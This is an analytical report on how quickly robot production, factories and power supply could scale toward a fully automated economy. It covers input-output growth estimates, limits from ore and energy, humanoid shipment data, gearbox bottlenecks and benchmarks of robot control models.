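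The tables are also less detailed than they appear. They list purchases of materials for 398 industries, but capital per unit of output for only about 70 groups, so a maker of specialized optics gets the same figure as the rest of its group. A group average can therefore hide a shortage of one type of machine. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips might be hard to double every year even with enormous spending. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times. But he said he had not examined the question in detail and that a larger industry category could be hiding the bottleneck.

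The reader has the better argument, at least for the first few years. A missing part can still stop production if nothing can replace it, even if it makes up a small share of total cost. The accounts don't show how many firms can make a particular tool or how long a new firm would need to learn. Both matter much more when an industry has to double every year than when it grows by 3%.

Input-output analysis has produced one impressive forecast. In 1945, Wassily Leontief, who had developed the method in the 1930s, predicted US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. But that forecast covered only five years in an economy still run by people, so it is weak support for a calculation in which machinery's share of output rises 16-fold.

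### Fixed recipes

The equation also assumes that every industry keeps using the same inputs in the same proportions. Binder regards this as conservative, because firms chose today's methods to save on human labor at human wages. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes that industry no longer needs offices and other things that only human employees use, that average plants perform closer to the best ones, and that equipment is cheaper but wears out sooner. He also lets firms use more robot labor and less machinery. With these changes, his central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

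He finds some support in older tables. Assuming labor is free, the calculated maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because industry has steadily replaced workers with expensive equipment. A 1947 steel mill needed more people than a modern one but less capital per ton, so it would be the better design if robots were cheap.

Removing the offices is the most convincing of these changes and the one Binder is most confident in. The gain from old methods is more doubtful, because his calculation picks the cheapest method from any of five years for each product and assumes that the products are equivalent. A count of machines from 1947 would mean little, so the comparison for machinery depends on inflation-adjusted sales.

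Construction delays also limit the gains from faster methods. In the one-industry formula with a half-year delay, making capital ten times as productive raises the growth rate only about fourfold, which shortens the doubling time from 1.2 years to three and a half months.

Growth could also speed up as robots get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, from how fast costs have fallen in other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. Small animals can multiply that quickly, but multiplying robots would also require building chip factories.

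### Ores and energy

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits, and mining poorer ore takes more machinery. Copper would limit growth more than any other common metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about that much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the ore at the margin would then contain 0.37% copper, compared with 0.5% today, so miners would have to process about 1.4 times as much rock per tonne of copper. They would have to process 2 times as much if the economy were five times its current size, and 3.3 times as much if it were ten times its current size.

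Beyond that point the estimate becomes unreliable. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are inside ordinary rock instead of in separate grains of ore, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron is abundant. Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. One reader worried more about gold and silver, which electronics need, and estimated that extracting today's quantities from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. That would be necessary only after the richer deposits ran out.

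Oil is a much tighter limit. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building today's capital took about 500 billion barrels. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that vehicles and factories burn in the meantime. Growing it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, which is more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last far longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

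An automated economy would therefore need to run mostly on electricity from sources other than fossil fuels, which slows its growth. With plants running around the clock, Binder's growth rate falls from 0.79 a year with fossil fuels to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030. His main estimate accounts for both poorer ores and the switch to clean power by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers the rate only to 0.70. It therefore looks too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

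With the slower rates and Binder's average delay of about three and a half months, the delay formula gives a doubling time of 1.6 to 1.7 years, or about three years if half of output went to consumption. Even that may be optimistic for solar power, since a reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

Solar power grows slowly because the panels take a lot of industrial effort to make. A power source that needs T years to produce enough to replace itself can't grow faster than 1/T. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, T is 1.6 years for an electricity industry using current solar panels, which limits growth to 0.64 a year before counting any other industry's needs. Binder sketches a much lighter solar system whose parts would last only a year and which could reproduce in weeks, even counting the factories that build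 it. This design relies on new types of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, so it doesn't help estimate the first few doublings.

### Physical output and GDP

Binder's rates measure physical output, and he does not convert them into GDP. Suppose an economy produces $100 of machinery and $100 of nursing. Automation then increases machinery output 100-fold and cuts its price by 99%, while nursing stays the same. At the old prices, total output has grown about 50-fold, from $200 to $10,100. At the new prices, it has roughly doubled, from $101 to $200. Trammell makes a similar point in an interview with Epoch AI, saying that real GDP "is not a quantity". Output of steel, machinery and electricity could therefore double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly, so Binder's figures can't directly confirm a forecast that GDP will grow by 30% a year.

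The fastest-growing economy puts nearly everything it makes into more factories, so it doesn't need consumers who want a new car every other day, a concern one reader of the series raised. Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting because those that didn't would fall behind their rivals. He also notes that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

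A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings. Consumer demand could plausibly support growth for that long, but after that factory owners would need another reason to keep expanding, such as an arms race.

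## How fast robots, factories and power supply can be built

Forethought and Binder both estimate that a fully automated economy that already runs on robots could double about once a year. Today's economy has almost none of the robots that full automation would need, and few factories that make them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly that could change.

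One study considers a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. Demand for robots is then nearly unlimited and funding is not a constraint, but the robots still have to be built. The study assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers build them, and it largely sets aside robots that build more robots.

Production speed determines how long people keep doing most of the physical work after the date of full automation, though it doesn't change that date. It also limits how soon growth can accelerate.

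### Robot production in 2025

Denain and Rivière estimate output for five types of robot:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The largest number in the table has the least to do with replacing workers, since most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

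If all these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so their orders are a poor guide to the demand for humanoids as workers. But the trend is still some evidence of future growth. Humanoid makers have not yet needed highly automated production lines, and investment in these could keep output growing fast.

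The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because buyers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Quadrupeds can't lay bricks, but their motors and joints are much like a humanoid's, so their history is a fair guide to how fast factories can expand production of such machines.

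Robotic arms already do a lot of useful work, but the number made each year grows slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, and now have 5 million in operation. The federation expects installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, annual installations would double in ten years.

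A mature industry can speed up again, as the robot industry did when Chinese manufacturing expanded in the 2010s. Chinese installations rose by 20% in 2025. American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that US and Canadian manufacturers ordered 25% more robots in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year through 2029.

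### Humanoid production in 2026

The figure of 16,000 humanoids for 2025 matches the count in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The firm counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026) and more than 16,000 in the third quarter (reported in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). If the fourth quarter is like the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 total.

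That is a doubling time of about seven months. The increase from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter is closer to a doubling every eight months, so growth has slowed a little, but it has still surprised forecasters. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

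Other counts differ by a factor of two or more. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites a count of just over 13,000 humanoids from the research firm Omdia. Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that the robotics federation counts only about 7,000, because it includes only robots taller than 140 cm that are meant for professional work other than research and entertainment. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports 19,100 shipped worldwide. For the same period, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a Chinese industry group's count of more than 40,000 from China alone.

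The industry group did not disclose how it counted. The difference between robots built and robots sold explains little of the discrepancy. Company filings show that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and booked sales of 5,215, a gap of 9%. More likely, the counts are based on different definitions of a humanoid. This twofold discrepancy matters less for a long-range forecast than it seems, because one doubling takes about seven months at the current pace.

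Most of these robots still don't go to factories. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%. Manufacturing and warehousing together received about 4,000 robots. WAM cites a much higher figure of over 70% for "industrial and commercial" uses, but commercial uses may well include entertainment, such as theme park performances.

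Production capacity is also a poor guide to output. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, could build more than 6,000 robots a year by the end of 2025, but it sold only 1,079 full-size humanoids that year. It expects to ship 5,000 of its industrial model in 2026. UDN's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* reports that UBTECH plans to deliver more than 10,000 robots for industry over 2026 and 2027. AgiBot, the largest maker, had produced 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

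### What wars did to production

Denain and Rivière use wars to estimate how much a sudden surge in demand could speed up production. They compare how fast output grew before and after each shock. A multiplier of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column shows the second multiplier divided by the first.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
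| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude the two extremes, rubber and drones. This implies a doubling time of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

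Their scenario for humanoids begins with a demand shock at the end of 2027. By then they expect output to be about 200,000 a year, with growth having slowed to a doubling every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year. The shock raises that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, output is about 9 million a year at the lower rate and 34 million at the higher one, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

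Most of that increase comes from the assumed trend, not the shock. Even without acceleration, a nine-month doubling time would take output from 200,000 to about 3 million a year by the end of 2030. Market forecasters expect far less. IDC (2026) predicts 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and the firm WAM cites predicts half a million, up from about 60,000 in 2026.

Growing from 60,000 to 500,000 in four years means multiplying output by 1.7 each year. At that rate, output would be about 130,000 a year at the end of 2027, and the same wartime acceleration would raise it to between 2 and 7 million by the end of 2030. This range seems more believable than 10 to 30 million because it does not depend on a growth rate that Denain and Rivière themselves call anomalous.

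They are unsure whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Governments could order car factories to make aircraft, while robot buyers can only offer money. But a robot that can do most manual work could be worth far more than anything in the table, so buyers might pay a great deal. The rubber program is a warning that building an industry from almost nothing can be slow. It took four years despite enormous government funding and wartime urgency.

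### How long a factory takes

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build at best, though 10 to 12 months is more usual there. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months, and Ford converted its large Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

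Tesla has since converted a car production line in Fremont, California, to make its humanoid robot, Optimus. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), the last cars came off the line in early May 2026, and on October 21 the company announced that it had started making robots in the same space. The conversion took about five and a half months, slightly less time than the range in the study.

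But full production comes long after the first robot. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year but has not disclosed how many it makes. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on an earnings call that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least another year, which would be 17 months or more after the last car. He also said that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that output depends on the scarcest part.

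Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is about a million a year from one company, five times what Denain and Rivière assume for the whole world at that date. The target looks very optimistic, because Tesla doesn't expect to deliver robots to other businesses until around the end of 2027.

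The number of factories needed seems manageable. Denain and Rivière base their estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American firm Agility Robotics. It makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. They assume it could actually make 6,000 a year, or about 0.09 per square foot, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles per square foot. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take 110 million square feet, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

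The staffing figure is probably too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. If it builds 6,000 robots a year, the same ratio implies about 830,000 workers to build ten million a year. Denain and Rivière note that RoboFab's ratio is above the range for car plants but doesn't account for economies of scale. Neither figure includes the people who make the parts. But even 830,000 is a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, so a shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to hold production back.

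The difference between Chinese and Western construction times could matter more if trade in robots becomes restricted, because a country that can't buy from the fastest builders has to convert its own car plants or wait two years for new plants to be built. *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026), an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reports that the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and their components in late July 2026.

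### The gearbox limit

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. A motor spins fast but with little force. The reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The table shows how many humanoids current production could supply if every reducer went to them.

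| Type of reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planetary (load-bearing joints, such as thighs) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (often elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (tight spaces, such as wrists) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The current supply of reducers therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, or 30 times the output of 2025. The practical limit is lower because other machines need reducers too. Tesla's target of a million robots a year would take twice the current supply if Optimus used this mix of reducers.

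The robot in this calculation has fairly simple hands. Tesla's robot has dozens of actuators (motorized joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the additional reducers were strain wave reducers, a humanoid would need 56 of them instead of 12, and current production would supply only about 210,000 robots a year. Tesla's executives named the hand as the hardest piece of hardware, partly because of its custom gears.

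However, many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need dexterous hands, and better software has often made up for simple grippers. Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometers instead of nanometers and they don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

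If manufacturers had more reducers, other parts would soon run short. The current supply of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, is enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of planetary roller screws is enough for 1.5 million. Building 3 million humanoids a year would require expanding several industries at once. These estimates may be too low, though, because public data on the parts is scarce.

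### Output by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits into ranges for the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, three years after the shock:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

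The figures for humanoids are lower than those from the wartime cases because much of 2028 goes into building factories, leaving only about two years of fast production.

Humanoids and quadrupeds also draw on the same supply of planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds a year implies that each needs about four. Ten million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would need 120 million reducers, which is 40 times current output and more than the largest increase the study considers plausible. Five million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds would need 62 million, or about 21 times current output. Production could therefore reach the lower end of the plausible range for both types, but probably not the upper end for both.

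Three million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is a reasonable planning figure if robots that can do most manual work arrive by the end of 2027, a date the study assumes but does not predict. Without such a breakthrough, market forecasts of about half a million in 2030 are a better guide, and Omdia expects shipments to pass a million a year only in the early 2030s.

Robots that build robots could later raise all these figures. Denain and Rivière expect them to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production by speeding up construction, making components and collecting training data. The effect on final assembly would probably be small, because assembly needs few people. Robots would help more by running gear-grinding machines around the clock and by building more of those machines.

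### A workforce of 600 million robots

Suppose the world has 3.6 billion workers and half of them do physical work. If one robot can work as many hours as three people, replacing all 1.8 billion takes 600 million robots. The number made after t years is

N = q × (d / 0.693) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

where q is yearly output at the start and d is the doubling time of output in years. If output starts at 3 million a year and doubles every year, 2^t has to reach about 140, which takes a little over seven years. If output doubles every two years, it takes about twelve. Nobody retires a robot in this example. The table shows how many years other starting points would take.

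| Yearly output at the start | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 (roughly the level of 2026) | 13 | 24 |
| 1.5 million | 8 | 14 |
| 3 million | 7 | 12 |
| 10 million | 5 | 9 |

The doubling time of robot production matters more than the starting rate. Starting at 10 million robots a year instead of 3 million saves two or three years, while doubling output every year instead of every two years saves four or five.

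If world production reached 3 million robots a year at the end of 2030, there would be 600 million robots in 2038 or 2043, ten or fifteen years after the breakthrough in the study's scenario. People would still do most physical work for nearly all of that time because, in either case, more than half of the robots would be built in the last two years.

Robots wearing out would add little time, because production grows so fast that most robots are nearly new. If 10% of robots wore out each year, the seven years would become 7.3 and the twelve would become 13.

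A bigger problem is that, in the faster case, factories would be making about 420 million robots a year when the total reached 600 million. Replacing 10% of those robots each year would take only 60 million, so most factories would sit idle unless the economy could use many more robots than it once had workers. Investors who expected this would not build so many factories. If they stopped expanding capacity at 100 million robots a year, reaching 600 million would take nearly ten years instead of seven.

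### Why 4% of capital can take a decade

At Binder's price of $30,000 per robot body, 600 million robots would cost $18 trillion, or 4% of the world's $450 trillion of capital at the start of GATE. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid now costs about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 made each year. He suggests that the cost could fall 20% with each doubling of production, as in solar energy, which would bring it to $30,000 at a little over 400,000 robots a year.

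Estimates of how much costs fall per doubling in other industries range from 5 to 40%. At 5%, a robot would still cost about $66,000 when output reached 3 million a year. At that price, 600 million robots would cost $39 trillion, or 9% of the world's capital, which would still be affordable over ten years.

Money is therefore not the main obstacle. GATE's planner could buy all 600 million robots in one year for about 8% more than the normal price, but only because the price increase in the model depends on the size of the order relative to all the world's capital. That capital includes office towers, which can't grind gears. Selling a tower only changes who owns it and doesn't give the world more gear-grinding machines.

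Building 600 million humanoid robots would take 11,000 years at the 2026 rate of about 54,000 a year. Production would have to grow several thousandfold before an order of that size became routine, and each doubling requires new factories, new machines for those factories, and suppliers that expand at the same pace.

To capture this delay, a model would need a separate stock of robot-making capacity that can itself grow only so fast.

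### Electricity for robots

Denain and Rivière's limits come from factories and components, but electricity could also be a limit. Assuming a robot uses 500 watts on average, 600 million robots would use 300 gigawatts around the clock. Tesla told shareholders that it would have 400 megawatts of computing for AI training by the end of 2026. The robots would need as much power as 750 installations of that size, not counting the power used by the mines, steel mills and factories needed to make them.

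Supplying the power on time is harder than supplying the total amount. If robot production doubles every year, half of the 600 million robots are built in the final year, so demand for power grows by 150 gigawatts in twelve months. If a new power plant takes five years to build, including its transformers and grid connection, utilities would have to start the plants for the last robots before the demand appeared, when the world had only about 15 million robots, a fortieth of the final number.

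These waits can overlap. A developer who orders transformers on the day construction begins waits only for whichever takes longer. One who can't order them until the grid operator approves the connection waits for the approval and then for the transformers. Faster transformer production would help the second developer a good deal but might not help the first at all.

Robots are fairly flexible users of power, which makes the problem easier. UBTECH's newest industrial robot has two batteries that can be swapped in 30 seconds, according to UDN, so its owner could charge spare batteries whenever electricity is plentiful. That requires more batteries, however. Tesla says that battery supply is what limits its production of vehicles, and it also describes grid constraints and the availability of power as reasons why data centers buy its large storage batteries. (Tesla sells those batteries, so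 it has an interest in saying this.)

Power plants are a small part of the ordinary capital that robots need. US capital input grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. If a country's capital is worth two and a half years of output and wears out at 5% a year, the country would have to invest about 43% of its output to expand that capital by 12% a year. That investment rate would be exceptional for a whole country, and its capital would still take six years to double.

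Robots could start work in existing buildings and use existing tools, so the first few hundred million would not have to wait for all of this. But to double physical output, the economy would also need more trucks, warehouses and power lines. At 12% a year, building these would take about as long as building the robots in the faster case.

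## What robots can do now

Building robots at that speed would be useful only if they could do the work. A robot can fail at a task because the machine is too weak or clumsy, or because the software that controls it isn't good enough. One way to find out which is to have a person operate the same machine by remote control. If the person can do a task that the software can't, the machine is capable enough and the robot needs better software.

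In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), operators wearing a virtual-reality headset steered a Unitree G1 humanoid through five tasks and recorded 100 demonstrations of each. The researchers then trained several control models on the recordings and gave each model 25 attempts per task. No model ever completed a task, and the best one met 23% of the intermediate goals on average.

The humanoid's body was good enough for these five tasks, but its control was not. This may not hold for other physical work, because the robot had simple grippers instead of hands and the researchers chose tasks that such a robot can do. The operators may also have been much slower than someone using their own hands.

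### How a robot learns a task

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. The most common kind today is a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text, so it can recognize a mug and interpret "put the mug on the coaster". They then train it on recordings of people operating robots. At each moment in a recording, the model receives the camera images and the instruction and predicts the operator's next movement. For a robot with two six-jointed arms, that means 14 numbers: 12 joint positions and two gripper openings. Training adjusts the model until its numbers are close to the operator's.

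Other developers start from models that generate video. *X2Real* (2026) describes these world-action models, which predict both the robot's movements and how the scene will change. A newer approach uses a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any robot training. The model takes camera images and either outputs coordinates for the gripper or writes a program that moves it. These programs can depend heavily on human help. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models at writing them and found that success fell when the researchers removed ready-made functions designed by people.

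Policies that copy people have a well-known weakness. A small error puts the robot in a position that none of the recordings cover, so its next prediction is worse, and the errors pile up. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), moving the camera or the objects usually does more harm than changing the lighting or the background. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), one small policy succeeded in 18% of 50 trials under familiar conditions and 8% of 40 under unfamiliar ones. (That is nine successes against three, so the exact size of the drop means little.)

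More varied recordings would help, but they are expensive. A thousand copies of a software agent can practice at once, and restarting after a failure takes almost no effort. A robot practices in real time, and someone may have to tidy up after it. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) tracked how a low-cost arm spent its time while practicing on its own. During its first session, the arm spent most of its running time on failed attempts. Returning to its starting position and locating objects took up about a quarter of its time overall, and people had to deal with cubes that it had knocked out of reach.

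Simulation avoids most of these costs because a simulated table resets instantly. But a real robot's camera can be slightly out of place, and its arm can sag. Nguyen and colleagues note that such differences from the simulation limit how well simulated results predict real ones, so developers still need physical trials.

### Tests outside the laboratory

*RoboArena* (2025) compared seven policies in more than 600 paired trials on real robots at several sites. The resulting ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough to use.

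Nguyen and colleagues also measured success rates, in a much larger test from September 17 to October 28, 2026. Evaluators in homes, offices, parks, food courts and factories made up tasks from whatever was at hand. Two systems then attempted each task, one after the other, without any training for it. The test included 5,699 of these comparisons at 124 sites and covered five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose models.

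No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories, which included stacking, opening things and handling cloth. The systems' combined success rate was 31% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

Results were far better after the researchers trained the models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, recorded with the same robot in the same place. The best model then succeeded 82% of the time on a cheap single arm, 84% on a research arm and 94% on a two-armed robot, but the humanoid still completed nothing. Success also varied widely by task. One model opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. A factory that can record demonstrations for each workstation could therefore use such robots well before they can do chores in an unfamiliar house.

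General-purpose models did surprisingly well, though they were not designed to control robots. In 901 of the comparisons, a general-purpose model was matched against a specialized vision-language-action model. The general-purpose model got further in 394 of these and the specialized model in 265, while the other 242 were ties.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VIA*, obtained a much higher success rate with GPT-6 Astra. They gave the model a screen where it could position a virtual gripper and check the result before moving the real one. Using a wheeled robot, the model pulled a chain to turn on a lamp, put a toy in a drawer, folded a towel, wiped a mark off a table and opened a basket. It succeeded in 24 of 25 trials.

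That is far from 13%, but the tests differ in almost every way. Hu and colleagues chose five tasks in advance and ran each five times, and the model could rehearse every movement on the screen. Their result is good evidence that a general-purpose model can do such tasks, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed at whatever task a stranger thinks up.

Time also explains part of the difference. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) allowed only 40 actions per attempt. It tested nine general-purpose models on a two-armed robot, giving each model 20 attempts at each of six tasks and credit for partial progress. The best average score was 48%. The models usually made steady progress until they ran out of actions or did something irreversible, such as knocking an object off the table. The exception was a task that required standing up two bottles.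 In 180 attempts, the models stood up one bottle six times and never managed both.

The models were also slow. Leet and colleagues divided the tasks into steps, such as putting one object in a safe. A person might need five seconds for that step, which costs about 4 cents at $30 an hour. The table's comparison with a person is based on that assumption.

| | Time per completed step | Computing cost per completed step |
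| --- | --- | --- |
| Person (assumed) | 5 seconds | $0.04 (wages) |
| Fastest model setting (GPT-6 Astra) | 1.1 minutes | $4.51 |
| Cheapest model setting (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 4.2 minutes | $0.38 |

The fastest setting took about 13 times as long as a person and cost about 100 times as much, not counting the price of the robot.

These gaps are closing quickly. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled every 54 days, and the lowest cost per step fell by a factor of six in under two months. But both trends are based on only a few models, and a score of 48% can double only once more. After that, progress will have to be measured by fewer failures and faster work.

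### Robots shipped and robots at work

Shipments are a poor measure of how much work robots do. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most of the humanoids shipped are still in labs and showrooms. Even the 4,000 or so that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 may not work full time.

BMW ran one of the longest trials. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a Figure 02 humanoid spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It worked for about 1,250 hours, or 26 hours a week, and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or one every 50 seconds. This was its only task, and it worked in an area that BMW had prepared for it. Carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons with human workers, so the trial is better evidence of the robot's endurance than of its speed.

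According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, humanoid robots at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 and a fixed robotic arm can take as little as 10. The factory uses humanoids anyway because it often changes what its lines make, and humanoids are easier to move to another job than a fixed arm.

In a year, ZhaoFeng's robots handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. At the stated pace, one robot would need 600 to 700 hours to handle that many parts, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots. There were at least a dozen, so they averaged less than 90 hours each that year, and counting each robot as a worker would greatly overstate how much work they did.

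Their success rate is above 98%, but a robot that loads about 95 parts an hour and fails at 2% of them still fails about twice an hour. If a worker can fix each failure in a minute, one person could look after perhaps 20 or 30 robots. But if each failure stops the production line, the robots are probably not worth having.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, has a 98% success rate in Amazon warehouses and an estimated operating cost of $10 to $12 an hour. If Digit were as slow as ZhaoFeng's robots, which take two and a half times as long as a person, the work a person does in an hour would cost $25 to $30, leaving little or no saving over a human wage. Centrum.cz notes that nobody has publicly documented that humanoids on a factory line pay for themselves.

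Work around customers is less predictable. AgiBot put six of its humanoids in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and streamed the result. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings and 147 coffees. Excluding greetings, that is about seven tasks per robot per hour. The shelf-stocking robot couldn't keep up with sales. The cleaning robot came across a full trash can, wandered out of the store and didn't return. AgiBot ran the event as publicity, so the robots would probably do worse in an ordinary week.

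Robots do far more paid work on the road. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, provides more than 450,000 paid rides a week in over 15 cities. If a taxi driver gives 100 rides a week, that replaces the work of about 4,500 drivers. City streets are as unpredictable as most workplaces, so unpredictability alone doesn't rule robots out. But most manual work consists of handling objects, which a driverless car only has to avoid hitting.

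Homes also have plenty of robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière note that sales of robotic lawn mowers are growing by over 300% a year. Both machines do one job on a floor or a lawn, and neither has to grasp objects.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that machines struggle with many tasks that people find easy. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give the example of sorting recycling by hand, which takes hardly any thought but is much harder to automate than drafting a legal brief, which takes expertise but no physical skill. The usual explanation is that animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Picking up a cup feels simple only because the brain does the difficult part without our noticing.

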